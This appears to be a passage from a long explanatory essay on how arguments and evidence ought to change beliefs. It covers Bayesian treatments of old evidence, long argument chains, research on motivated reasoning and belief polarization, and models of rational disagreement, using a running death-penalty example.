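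Glymour points out that scientists commonly argue for their theories from evidence that was already known. Copernicus relied on observations made over thousands of years, and Newton on laws of planetary motion that Kepler had already published.

One reply is that physicists should use the credence they would have had in the shift if they hadn't known about it, but Glymour doubts that any such figure exists. Belief in the shift grew gradually over decades of calculation, so it is unclear which earlier credence to use. Physicists would also have to study the history of their subject before judging a theory, and they don't do this. Garber accepts that some version of this reply may explain why we still call Mercury's orbit good evidence for relativity. But it can't explain why Einstein became more confident in 1915.

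Garber answers that Einstein did learn something, namely that his theory implied the shift. Garber treats "the theory implies the evidence" as a single statement that a person can be unsure about, like a statement about the weather. His small model covers only the problem at hand, and he compares it to a pocket calculator rather than a scientific robot. It requires very little logic of its user, mainly that someone certain of both the theory and the implication also be certain of the evidence.

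In his numerical example, the evidence is already certain, and the scientist is 40% sure of the theory and 40% sure of the implication. Her credences divide up like this:

| | The theory implies the evidence | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is true | 30% | 10% |
| The theory is false | 10% | 50% |

When she discovers the implication, only the left-hand column remains possible. The theory is true in 30 of that column's 40 parts, so her confidence in it rises from 40% to 75%. The discovery has the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, because she had thought the implication 75% probable if the theory was true and about 17% probable if it was false.

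The effect depends on how she filled in the table. With 16% and 24% in the top row and 24% and 36% in the bottom row, she would still be 40% sure of the theory and of the implication, but discovering the implication would not make her any surer of the theory. Garber proves that a table like the first one is always possible in the cases that matter. He doesn't prove that a reasonable person must have one, and he says that historians would still have to check whether scientists' beliefs fitted his account. His account does explain why a theory gains no support from evidence that its inventor designed it to fit, since the inventor knew from the start that the theory implied the evidence.

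Glymour agrees that discovering a connection is what matters, but he doubts that the connection is simply implication, and he thinks degrees of belief are a by-product of whatever makes evidence relevant. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects Garber's approach entirely and maintains that classical Bayesian theory can solve the problem on its own. Later writers have extended Garber's method to theories that explain the evidence without strictly implying it, but *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these extensions are either unsound or poorly motivated. Whether Garber solved Glymour's problem is still disputed, but his model shows how Martin could know both facts about the neighbouring state and still learn something from his friend.

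### A market in unproved claims

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a general standard for guessing well about claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They imagine a market with a share for every mathematical statement, worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner's credence in a statement is the price at which she will buy or sell its share. A slow theorem-prover settles the statements one after another. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from her while risking only a limited amount.

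This test is less demanding than the Dutch book. She can lose a little money to a bookmaker who happens to know one digit of pi, and that doesn't show she is irrational. But her prices must not contain a pattern that a quick trader could exploit again and again. If the price of some statement swung up and down forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so her prices must eventually settle. Unless there is a fast way to predict the late digits of pi, she must learn to give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7. She also learns that two answers can't both be right before she can tell which one is.

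They prove that a computer program can meet this standard, and that its credences become fully consistent in the limit. They admit that the program is no use in practice, because it wastes its resources and most of what they can prove about it concerns the very long run. They open their paper by asking how much a theorem about the gaps between prime numbers should raise our confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but they give no figure. They concede in the 2017 paper that the way the program updates its credences is "not very transparent". They make a good case that thinking alone can rationally change a belief, but Martin can't use their work to decide how far to change his mind when he hears a particular argument.

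### What a valid argument requires

Simple arithmetic is more helpful for everyday arguments. Suppose Martin's friend leaves deterrence aside and argues as follows:

- A punishment that sometimes kills innocent people is wrong.
- The death penalty sometimes kills innocent people.
- Therefore the death penalty is wrong.

This argument is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Martin is 90% sure of each premise but only 30% sure of the conclusion, which is inconsistent. Each premise has a 10% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 20%. The chance that both are true is therefore at least 80%, and the conclusion must be at least that likely. This holds whether or not the premises are independent.

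When an argument shows someone that their beliefs conflict, something has to change, but the argument doesn't settle what. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, distinguishes argument from reasoning, by which he means changing one's view. In revising beliefs, he writes, "There is subtracting as well as adding." Logic can show that certain premises imply a conclusion, but it doesn't follow that anyone who believes the premises should come to believe the conclusion. The conclusion may be so implausible that the sensible response is to drop a premise.

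All of the following would make Martin's credences consistent:

| | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| He accepts the conclusion | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| He gives up the moral principle | 40% | 90% | 30% |
| He doubts both premises | 65% | 65% | 30% |
| He compromises | 80% | 80% | 60% |

In the third and fourth rows, the argument makes Martin lose much of his confidence in at least one belief other than his view on the death penalty. A pollster who asked him only about the death penalty would wrongly conclude that the argument had failed.

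If Martin had never connected the three claims and treated them as independent, Bayes' rule can give a single answer. He gave a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 56.7%, to the combination in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The argument shows that this combination is impossible. If he rules it out and scales up the probabilities of the other seven combinations proportionally, from a total of 43.3% to 100%, his confidence in the conclusion rises from 30% to 69%, and his confidence in each premise falls from 90% to 77%.

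Now suppose that Martin's cousin is also 90% sure of each premise, but only 1% sure that the death penalty is wrong. If she follows the same procedure, her confidence in the conclusion rises to just 5%, and her confidence in each premise falls to about 50%. She has understood the argument as well as Martin did, but it has mainly made her doubt the premises. A successful argument against a belief held with great confidence may usually have this effect.

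Harman would doubt that anyone reasons like this. The number of combinations doubles with every claim, so thirty claims have more than a billion. He thinks, as Quine does, that people look for the smallest change that leaves them with a coherent and explanatory picture of the world. He also thinks that someone who finds that her beliefs conflict, and can't see which one to give up, may reasonably live with the contradiction for a while and try to keep it from affecting the rest of her thinking. He thinks most people should treat paradoxes this way.

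Sometimes people can't find the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives the hypothetical example of a surprising result in arithmetic whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. It would be strange to blame someone for failing to believe it. Martin has less excuse, because his friend's argument has only two premises and he has just heard both.

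### Long chains and small steps

Doubts about individual premises accumulate as an argument gets longer. If a person is 95% sure of each of ten independent premises, there is about a 60% chance that all ten are true. If she is 90% sure of each, the chance is about 35%.

These figures are minimum probabilities for the conclusion, which might be true for some other reason even if a premise is false. They also depend on the premises being independent. If all ten premises rest on the same source and are either all true or all false, the chance that all are true is the same as the chance that any one is. At the other extreme, where no two are ever false together, ten premises at 95% are all true only half the time, and ten at 90% may never all be true. So anyone judging an argument has to count its steps and also ask whether the same mistake would undermine several of them.

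A persuader can take advantage of the way small doubts add up over a long argument. Suppose Martin's friend wants to convince him that the state should abolish prisons, and argues for it in ten steps, asking after each one whether he agrees. Martin is 90% sure of each step, so he says yes every time. His friend then tells him that he has accepted the conclusion. But Martin has agreed only that each step is probably true, not that all ten probably are. If the steps are independent, he can stand by all his answers and still consistently think the conclusion is about 65% likely to be false.

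If he were instead 95% sure of each step, he would have to be at least 60% sure of the conclusion. He couldn't reject it without becoming less sure of some of the steps, though a small drop would be enough. The table below applies the striking-out procedure to someone who starts out 10% sure of the conclusion and hasn't connected it with the premises.

| Premises | Confidence in each | Chance that all are true | Conclusion afterwards | Each premise afterwards |
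|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 22% | 89% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 15% | 85% |

With two premises, rejecting the conclusion means seriously doubting something that seemed nearly certain. With ten, the doubt is spread so thinly that the person can go on believing every step and still reject the conclusion, though she may not be able to say which step is wrong. In the last two rows, "I can't find the mistake, but I think there is one" is a fair report of what she ought to think, even if it sounds evasive. Harman similarly argues that a reasonable person who knows she is fallible should believe that at least one of her beliefs is false, even though she can't say which.

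She shouldn't ignore the argument altogether, because in the middle row of the same table her confidence in the conclusion rises from 10% to 22%. A general policy of refusing clever arguments would need further justification.

The bat-and-ball puzzle states its premises, so nobody doubts them. Martin's friend has no premises that secure. Even when the premises of a long proof are beyond doubt, the reasoning can contain mistakes. Someone with a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of a hundred steps has only a 37% chance of finishing without one.

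A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can do a lot to make up for this. If two independent ten-step arguments each have a 60% chance of resting entirely on true premises, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them does. Something similar helped the astronomers who studied Mercury. As Glymour recounts, Leverrier and Newcomb both used an approximation without proving that it was safe, so the entire anomaly might have been a mathematical error. In 1912 Eric Doolittle calculated the shift by a completely different method that didn't need the approximation, and got almost the same value as Newcomb.

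## The view that people reason to protect what they already believe

Martin might answer his friend by pointing out that the neighbouring state hired a lot of police in the year it abolished the death penalty, which could have kept murders down. This is a fair reply. But if murders had gone up, he might have taken the rise as proof that the death penalty deters murder and never asked what else had changed that year. Each of his objections may be sensible, but he looks for them only when he dislikes the conclusion.

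Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when the wish to reach a particular conclusion, rather than an accurate one, steers people's reasoning. Those who think it is common believe that people try to be fair and mostly don't notice when they aren't. They don't usually accuse people of lying to themselves.

### Wanting a conclusion and having to justify it

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes wanting the right answer, whatever it is, from wanting a particular answer. Experimenters can strengthen the first motive by telling people that they will have to justify their judgments to others. People then usually think harder and rely less on first impressions and stereotypes. In experiments by Tetlock, however, telling people this made no difference if they heard it after seeing the evidence.

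Kunda thinks that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept it only if they succeed. This makes them feel objective. They don't notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they might have built the opposite case if they had wanted the opposite conclusion.

The wish can affect what she remembers. Kunda and two colleagues led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion that way. Those led to value introversion recalled more times when they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them faster. When the researchers tried this on people they already knew to be extraverts or introverts, both groups shifted their descriptions of themselves towards the favoured trait, but the extraverts still called themselves much more extraverted than the introverts did.

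Motivation can also affect which standards a person applies. Ginossar and Trope told people how common green cars were and asked how likely it was that a certain car was green. People usually ignore such background figures. But when asked to answer as the lawyer for the green car company, the participants used the figure, and gave much lower estimates if green cars were rare. Kunda admits that the participants may just have thought harder about the problem.

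Finally, the wish can affect how hard she looks for faults. Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Men presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but weren't at risk, and heavy and light consumers among them didn't differ in this way. In a later study, readers threatened by the evidence rated its methods as less sound than other readers did, though they still recognized which parts of the research were stronger.

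The wish to believe something may have little direct effect on reasoning. Kunda suggests that it may only lead people to ask whether the conclusion they want is true. People who are testing a claim tend to look for cases that fit it, whether or not they care about the answer, and this habit could account for the rest of the bias. One finding she cites suggests a remedy. People told to be objective still judged unwelcome research more harshly, but people asked what they would have thought of the same study if it had come out the other way did not. Martin's friend could ask him what he would have said about the police if murders had risen.

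### What this predicts about argument

Kunda's account implies that unwelcome arguments usually change people's beliefs, but by less than they should. She holds that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and that strong arguments often lead them to accept conclusions they dislike. Other versions of the view predict that an unwelcome argument will have no effect, or will make the hearer more confident that it is wrong.

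To compare these possibilities with numbers, suppose Martin is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. He hears four independent arguments against deterrence, each of which should get a likelihood ratio of 2. He then hears four equally good arguments for deterrence and gives them full weight.

| How Martin treats each unwelcome argument | After four against | After four more in favour |
|---|---|---|
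| Gives it full weight (a ratio of 2) | 36% | 90% |
| Discounts it (a ratio of 1.25) | 79% | 98% |
| Dismisses it (a ratio of 1) | 90% | 99.3% |
| Moves away from it (a ratio of 1.25 the other way) | 96% | 99.7% |

Someone who hears a balanced debate and weighs both sides fairly ends up where he started. If he gives unwelcome arguments less weight without dismissing them, each one still moves him toward the other side, but the debate as a whole leaves him surer than before. An opponent who did the same would also become surer, so the two would polarize, or move further apart.

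So people can polarize after hearing both sides even if no argument backfired. To test whether one did, an experimenter has to show some people only the unwelcome side. The result in the last row could occur if attacking an argument brought to mind more support for Martin's view than the argument took away, but it is a much bolder prediction than the one in the second row.

### Impressions that outlive their evidence

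An even simpler test is to give people evidence and then take it away. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, did this in two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly a measure of social sensitivity, and the experimenters then gave each of them a false score. *Belief Perseverance*, a short web summary from Changing Minds, lists the scores as 10, 17 or 24 right out of 25.

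Afterwards the experimenters explained that they had assigned the scores at random, before anyone had looked at a note. Such a score has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence of ability, so the participants should have returned to their earlier views of themselves. They understood and accepted the explanation, but the false scores still influenced how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do in future.

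In the second experiment, observers watched the participants do the task and heard the explanation too. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard found that the observers also kept their first impressions, although they had no obvious stake in how good a stranger was at judging suicide notes. This persistence is often treated as a case of people protecting their beliefs, but it's hard to see what the observers were protecting. A likelier explanation is that people who hear a score think of reasons for it, and keep those reasons after the score is withdrawn. When the experimenters also described this tendency for impressions to persist, the participants' mistaken views of themselves generally disappeared.

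The beliefs in the experiment were also new, and nobody's friendships depended on them, so the experiment can't directly show much about deeply held beliefs. It does make it less surprising that someone might keep believing what he inferred from evidence he now admits was worthless.

### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

The most famous experiment in this area is about Martin's own question. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argued that people with strong opinions accept supporting evidence at face value but examine opposing evidence critically, a tendency known as biased assimilation. They therefore predicted that the same mixed evidence would move people on opposite sides further apart.

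The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm and consistent views, half supporting the death penalty and half opposing it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. The students first saw only a study's result, then read about its methods, along with criticisms and the investigators' replies. They rated the study and said how far it had changed their views, on scales from −8 to 8.

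Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reprint the results, which include these averages:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing was the study that found deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing was the study that found none? | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 |
| Reported change in belief in deterrence | 1.4 | −1.8 |

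Both sides found the study they agreed with more convincing, and both said that they had become more committed to their original view.

The students had reacted differently when they had seen only the results. Supporters of the death penalty who read that it didn't deter murder said they had become less sure that it did, and opponents who read the opposite result said they had become somewhat more inclined to believe in deterrence. These shifts reversed only after the students read the details and criticisms. Kunda concludes that people refute unwelcome evidence if they can and believe it if they can't. The experimenters supplied the criticisms, however, so the study doesn't show whether the students would have thought of any themselves.

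The main weakness is that the students judged their own change of mind. Someone who has just written a paragraph attacking a study may well feel surer than before, even if he would give the same answer to the original question. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four follow-up studies and found substantial biased assimilation. On capital punishment, they again found polarization in the changes people reported. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's attitudes before and after has found polarization.

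Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, are slightly less dismissive of polarization. They conclude that some people, but not many, go from a moderate position to an extreme one after seeing mixed evidence. They treat a move from neutral to moderate as closer to working out what one thinks. Their conclusion is compatible with finding no polarization on average, since a few people could polarize without changing the average.

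The other weakness is the lack of a comparison group. All 48 students saw both studies, so nobody can tell what effect either study had on its own. Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure online with 118 people. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points towards the death penalty and opponents 3.1 points away from it, even more than the Stanford students had. The apparent polarization depended on these self-reports. The researchers also randomly varied how much evidence for each side other participants saw, and both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence.

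The biased ratings did replicate. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 4.1 points more convincing than the other study, and opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. But as Guess and Coppock point out, a person can call a study poor and still learn something from it. Martin could complain about his friend's figures and still become less confident in his view, dropping from 95% to 90%.

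### Choosing what to read and arguing back

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) thought that psychologists had failed to find polarization because the arguments they tested were too bland to annoy anyone, and because a single question is a crude measure of an attitude. Someone already at the end of the scale can't register a more extreme view. Taber and Lodge took their arguments from real pressure groups and political parties, and measured attitudes before and after with six questions. The participants, 126 in one study and 136 in the other, were students on introductory politics courses at Stony Brook University, and were repeatedly instructed to be even-handed.

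Each student dealt with gun control in one half of the session and affirmative action in the other. In the first half, students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled only by its source, such as the National Rifle Association. The most politically knowledgeable third of students chose sources on their own side 70% to 75% of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control opened an average of six arguments from their own side and two from the other.

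Choosing sources likely to agree with you in this way is called selective exposure, and it could polarize even people who judge every argument fairly. If Martin started at 90% and read six arguments for deterrence and two against, each with a ratio of 2, he would end up above 99%. He ought to allow for having picked the sources, just as he should for the friend who searched ten states for a good example. It isn't clear how common selective exposure is, and Taber and Lodge call the earlier evidence uncertain. In their own data, selective exposure was consistently stronger among knowledgeable students, but not consistently stronger among those with strong opinions.

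In the second half, the students rated the strength of four arguments on each side of the other issue. They rated arguments for their own side as stronger, though those who knew little about politics or didn't feel strongly showed little or no such tendency. Students with more knowledge or stronger opinions spent about four to seven seconds (25% to 50%) longer on each unwelcome argument than on a welcome one. In the second study, students also wrote down their thoughts about some of the arguments. The unwelcome ones prompted more thoughts, nearly all of them hostile. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had already found in two experiments that people spend longer on arguments they disagree with, try harder to refute them and judge them weaker.

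Mercier and Sperber also expect people to be demanding about other people's reasons. These students, though, were demanding mainly about reasons they didn't like.

Taber and Lodge did find polarization without relying on people's own reports of how they had changed. After rating a balanced set of arguments about affirmative action, the most knowledgeable students had attitudes that were roughly 27% more extreme than before. Students with strong opinions and those who had rated the arguments most one-sidedly also became more extreme on both issues, while those who had rated them more evenly did not.

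This is probably the best evidence for the stronger form of the view, but it has gaps. Each subgroup had only about forty students. Every student saw arguments from both sides, so the experiment can't show whether an unwelcome argument by itself moved anyone away from its conclusion. No group answered the questions twice without reading any arguments, so some of the change might have come from simply thinking about the issue. The link between one-sided ratings and polarization is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a student who had good reasons for finding one side's arguments better would rate them higher and also end up more firmly on that side.

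Kraft, Lodge and Taber (2015) later applied the idea more widely in *Why People "Don't Trust the Evidence"*. They review studies of public beliefs about science and conclude that ideologues are excessively sceptical of scientific evidence, whatever the subject.

Still, Taber and Lodge say it may be perfectly reasonable to give a lot of weight to a carefully formed opinion, especially when the new information comes from political opponents with an agenda. On that reading, they note, "skepticism" could replace "bias" throughout their article. But they think it is unreasonable to distort every piece of news until it supports one's beliefs, because then no event could correct those beliefs.

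### Beliefs that show which side you are on

None of this explains why anyone would want to keep believing in deterrence. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) proposes that people protect a belief when giving it up could damage their standing in a group that matters to them. The paper calls this identity-protective cognition.

They argue that someone who is wrong about climate change loses nothing by it personally, because her own vote and shopping are too small to affect the climate. But if the people around her treat the belief as a sign of loyalty, she could lose their trust, and perhaps even work, by changing her mind. It may therefore make sense for her to protect the belief, even though people in a country where everyone does this will be slow to agree on facts they need to know. The Catholic who doubts transubstantiation is in a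 similar position. *When Beliefs Yield* supports this kind of explanation, reporting that biased assimilation and resistance to persuasion come partly from a wish to maintain one's identity.

Kahan and colleagues think that few factual beliefs ever become signs of membership in a group. Americans don't divide into camps over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. Their theory therefore predicts that evidence will persuade people normally on the great majority of factual questions, but will persuade them less well on the few that do signal membership.

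Surprisingly, the theory also predicts that being better with numbers can make people on opposite sides disagree more, because the skill helps them protect their standing. If they disagree because they don't understand the evidence, those who are better with numbers should disagree less.

To compare these ideas, the researchers gave 1,111 American adults a test of numerical ability and then a table of invented results. For some people, the table showed whether patients' rashes got better or worse with a new skin cream. For others, it showed whether crime rose or fell in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers could make the same numbers support either conclusion by swapping the column headings.

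The problem is harder than it looks. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of this kind:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime was more likely to rise in the cities without gun control, as the last column shows. At a glance, though, gun control looks harmful, because 223 is much larger than both 107 and 75. People in Kahan and colleagues' experiment had to work out the last column for themselves, and 59% got their problem wrong.

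Of the top 10% of scorers on the numerical test, 75% read the skin cream table correctly but only 57% read the gun table correctly. Politics seems to explain the difference. The researchers estimated that highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to get the gun problem right when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for less numerate people. The parties did not differ meaningfully on the skin cream problem.

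Kahan and colleagues explain this by selective effort. People accept the quick, mistaken reading when it suits them, even those who could have done better. When it doesn't suit them, they look again, and the more numerate are better able to find the right answer. Martin may be doing this if he checks his friend's arithmetic only when he dislikes the total.

The estimated difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference might have been quite small. Most later researchers have not found this difference.

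- Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, used immigration as the topic and tested 746 people in Western Europe. They report reproducing a motivated numeracy effect, but found no evidence that the highly numerate were more polarized.
- *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), a large study whose researchers had committed to their analysis in advance, didn't reproduce the original finding either.
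- Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested five contentious issues on a large, nationally representative sample of Americans. Numerate people read the tables more accurately whether or not the answer suited their politics.

It therefore seems unlikely that intelligence or skill generally makes people worse at accepting unwelcome facts. This gives reason to hope that education makes argument more effective.

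Stagnaro and colleagues did find the simpler effect, that people read a table more accurately when its result suits their politics, even after the researchers adjusted for prior beliefs. But misreading a table isn't the same as refusing to change one's mind, and none of these numeracy experiments was designed to measure how far people's beliefs moved afterwards. The adjustment also doesn't prove that the remaining gap in accuracy was caused by what people wanted to be true, so studies such as *The Fake News Effect* (2020) use designs that try to separate the influence of people's wishes from that of their prior beliefs.

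## The view that resisting a good argument is often rational

On 27 September 2018, Christine Blasey Ford told a US Senate committee that Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh had sexually assaulted her when they were teenagers. Kavanaugh denied it under oath the same day. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) compares a poll from before the hearing with one from a few days after it. In the first, 42% of Americans were unsure whom to believe, 32% believed Ford and 26% believed Kavanaugh. In the second, 22% were unsure, 45% believed Ford and 33% believed Kavanaugh. The split largely followed party, with 73% of Democrats believing Ford and 74% of Republicans believing Kavanaugh.

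Democrats and Republicans may have come to the hearing with different views about how often such accusations are true, how well people remember old events, and who was acting in good faith. Given those views, each side might have drawn the right conclusion from the same testimony, even though their answers look like attempts to protect what they believe. The polls can't show whether either side reasoned correctly, and by the second poll people had probably also heard days of partisan commentary.

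### Why shared evidence need not bring agreement

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that seems to rule out lasting disagreement between rational people. If two people follow Bayes' rule and see the same endless stream of evidence, and neither gives a probability of zero to anything the other thinks possible, then their predictions about future events will almost certainly become as close as you like. Robert Aumann proved a related theorem in 1976. If two people start with the same prior, and each knows the other's current credence, knows that the other knows hers, and so on, then their credences must be equal.

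Few real disputes meet these conditions. Martin and his friend didn't start with the same prior, so Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem puts no limit on how long two people will take to agree, and in the meantime the same evidence can make them disagree more.

Suppose two people are each 50% sure of some claim, and a source then asserts it. An honest source has a 90% chance of asserting the claim if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. A hostile source has a 30% chance of asserting it if it is true and a 70% chance if it is false, so a hostile source's assertion is evidence against the claim. The two people agree on these figures, but one is 90% sure that the source is honest and the other is only 20% sure.

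| Confidence that the source is honest | Chance of the assertion if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 33% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 42% | 58% | 42% |

The first person rises from 50% to 84% and the second falls to 42%. Both have followed Bayes' rule. Anyone less than one-third sure that the source is honest should move away from what it asserts. An experimenter who knew the source was honest would record such a move as backfire, and she would need a carefully designed study to distinguish it from motivated reasoning.

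An unwelcome claim can also reduce the hearer's trust in its source. If the trusting person had started at 10% instead of 50%, the assertion would have raised her confidence in the claim to 37% but lowered her confidence in the source's honesty from 90% to 71%. An honest source would seldom assert something so improbable, so the assertion is some evidence of hostility. This response is reasonable, though it means that a source loses credibility by delivering a true but surprising message.

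Enough evidence will eventually settle the matter if the source also makes claims that both people can check, because they then find out whether it is honest. But suppose they can't check anything, and a hostile source is the exact reverse of an honest one, backing true claims 10% of the time and false ones 90% of the time. A newspaper publishes a new report on the question every week, and nine in ten of its reports support the claim. Either the paper is honest and the claim is true, or the paper is hostile and the claim is false, and readers can't tell which, however many reports they read. The trusting reader will end up 90% sure of the claim and the distrustful one 20% sure. They will agree on how likely next week's report is to support the claim, which is the only kind of agreement that Blackwell and Dubins proved.

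*Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that ideally rational people may polarize even when they have access to shared evidence that grows without end.

### When people should move in opposite directions

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when the same evidence can rationally move people's beliefs in opposite directions. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob see that white is winning an unfinished game of chess between Smith and Jones. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. They agree about what the board shows and what makes a good player, and differ only on which colour Smith is playing.

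Martin and his cousin, who heard the same five arguments, had to move in the same direction because they agreed on each argument's likelihood ratio. To move in opposite directions, two people must disagree about some other fact that affects the evidence in some way besides making the claim more or less likely. The source's honesty is such a fact, because it affects what the source asserts whether or not the claim is true. Jern and colleagues show that if people's beliefs include no such fact, they can't move in opposite directions at all. Two opponents then can't even move towards each other, which people usually regard as the reasonable outcome.

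They use this idea to reinterpret Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment on the death penalty. In their version, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. She also thinks that researchers are biased towards the expert consensus. If the experts are right, the facts and the bias favour the same result, and a study will find it 90% of the time. If the experts are wrong, the facts and the bias favour opposite results, and a study could find either.

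Alice now reads two studies with opposite results. Such a conflict is much more likely if the experts are wrong. Since she thinks they probably disagree with her, the conflict is evidence that she is right, and her confidence rises from 80% to 88%. Bob's views are the reverse of hers, and his confidence in the same claim falls from 20% to 12%.

Batson had reported a similar result in 1975, after giving people only one piece of evidence. They read a story in which church leaders covered up proof that Jesus was not the son of God. Christians became surer of their faith, and sceptics became less sure that Christianity was true. Jern and colleagues suggest that the Christians expected true followers of Jesus to face challenges to their faith, and so may have taken the story as one such challenge.

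These explanations are ingenious, but someone free to choose the background beliefs could make almost any change of mind look rational. Jern and colleagues say they can't show that the participants held the beliefs in question, only that the experiments don't rule it out. Their account of the death penalty study may also explain a polarization that didn't happen, since the evidence for it was the students' own reports of how their views had changed.

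Their own experiment is better evidence because it gave participants their background beliefs. They showed 417 people a chart of how common four invented diseases were. Two belonged to one class and two to another, and participants judged which class a patient's disease belonged to. They then saw two test results that contradicted each other. In one condition, one test pointed to the most common disease in the more likely class, and the other pointed to a very rare disease in the other class. A doctor should then dismiss the second test as probably wrong and become more confident in her first diagnosis. In one of the researchers' numerical examples, her confidence would rise from 65% to 82%.

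Some people reasoned this way. When the researchers told participants that the two tests couldn't both be accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group whose tests gave no reason to prefer either result. Without that hint, 40% became less certain, which was the most common response. In a condition where the tests should have made people less certain, 63% did become less certain with the hint and 52% without it. So people with nothing at stake sometimes discount the less plausible of two results and grow more confident, though many don't even when they should.

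It is hard to know how often rational polarization happens outside the laboratory. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2009), in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, called it "not only possible but relatively common" in the models they considered. When they later generated probabilities at random for the three arrangements of beliefs that allow it, opponents moved further apart in 5% to 12% of trials. Real beliefs aren't random, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

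Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, go further and conclude that people "cannot be viewed as irrational" for polarizing the way Lord, Ross and Lepper's students seemed to. They imagine a question with five possible answers. One person is 96% sure of the second answer and another is 96% sure of the fourth, but the third is correct. In the simulations, noisy evidence for the third answer tends at first to increase the distance between the two people's beliefs, even though both people follow Bayes' rule. The beliefs eventually converge.

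The example works only with more than two possible answers. If the only question were whether the death penalty deters murder, and both people agreed on what the evidence was worth, their beliefs would have to move in the same direction. Brody and colleagues are also wrong to suggest that it is generally irrational to make oneself more uncertain. Martin became more uncertain when he went from 95% to 90%, as Bayes' rule required. Their simulation shows that polarization isn't proof of irrationality, but not that the students were rational, and they accept that not every such bias will turn out to be rational.

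### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

People also end up with different evidence because they look for mistakes in different places. When Martin objected that the neighbouring state had hired a lot of police, he pointed to a real weakness in his friend's argument, but he found it only because he disliked the conclusion. The philosopher Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, thinks this need not count against Martin.

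Kelly imagines Socrates arguing that the soul is immortal to Cebes, who thinks it isn't. Cebes might reason that the argument must be bad because its conclusion is false. Or his disbelief might lead him to study the argument closely until he notices that Socrates has used a word in two senses. In the second case, Cebes rejects the argument because of the flaw, which is as good a reason as it would be if someone who longed for immortality had found it.

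Kelly similarly argues that how far evidence supports a belief depends partly on which other explanations a person knows about. If a state with the death penalty has few murders, someone who believes in deterrence is likely to accept deterrence as the cause and look no further. An opponent is more likely to keep looking until she finds another cause, such as better policing. It may then be reasonable for them to reach different conclusions from the same data, because she knows of an explanation that the believer hasn't considered. Kelly says scientists also spend much more effort on results that conflict with an accepted theory than on results that fit it, and most people would think them foolish to do otherwise.

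But over time this habit gives a person a biased sample. Suppose Martin is 90% sure of deterrence and reads ten studies that support it and ten that count against it. Half of all studies have a fatal flaw that makes their results worthless, and the rest each have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of their conclusion. Martin checks only the unwelcome studies and correctly throws out five. If he then counts all ten welcome studies in full, he will end up 99.7% sure. But about five of those are probably worthless too, and since he doesn't know which, he should give each of the ten a ratio of only 1.4. The two sides then almost cancel out, and he ends up 89% sure.

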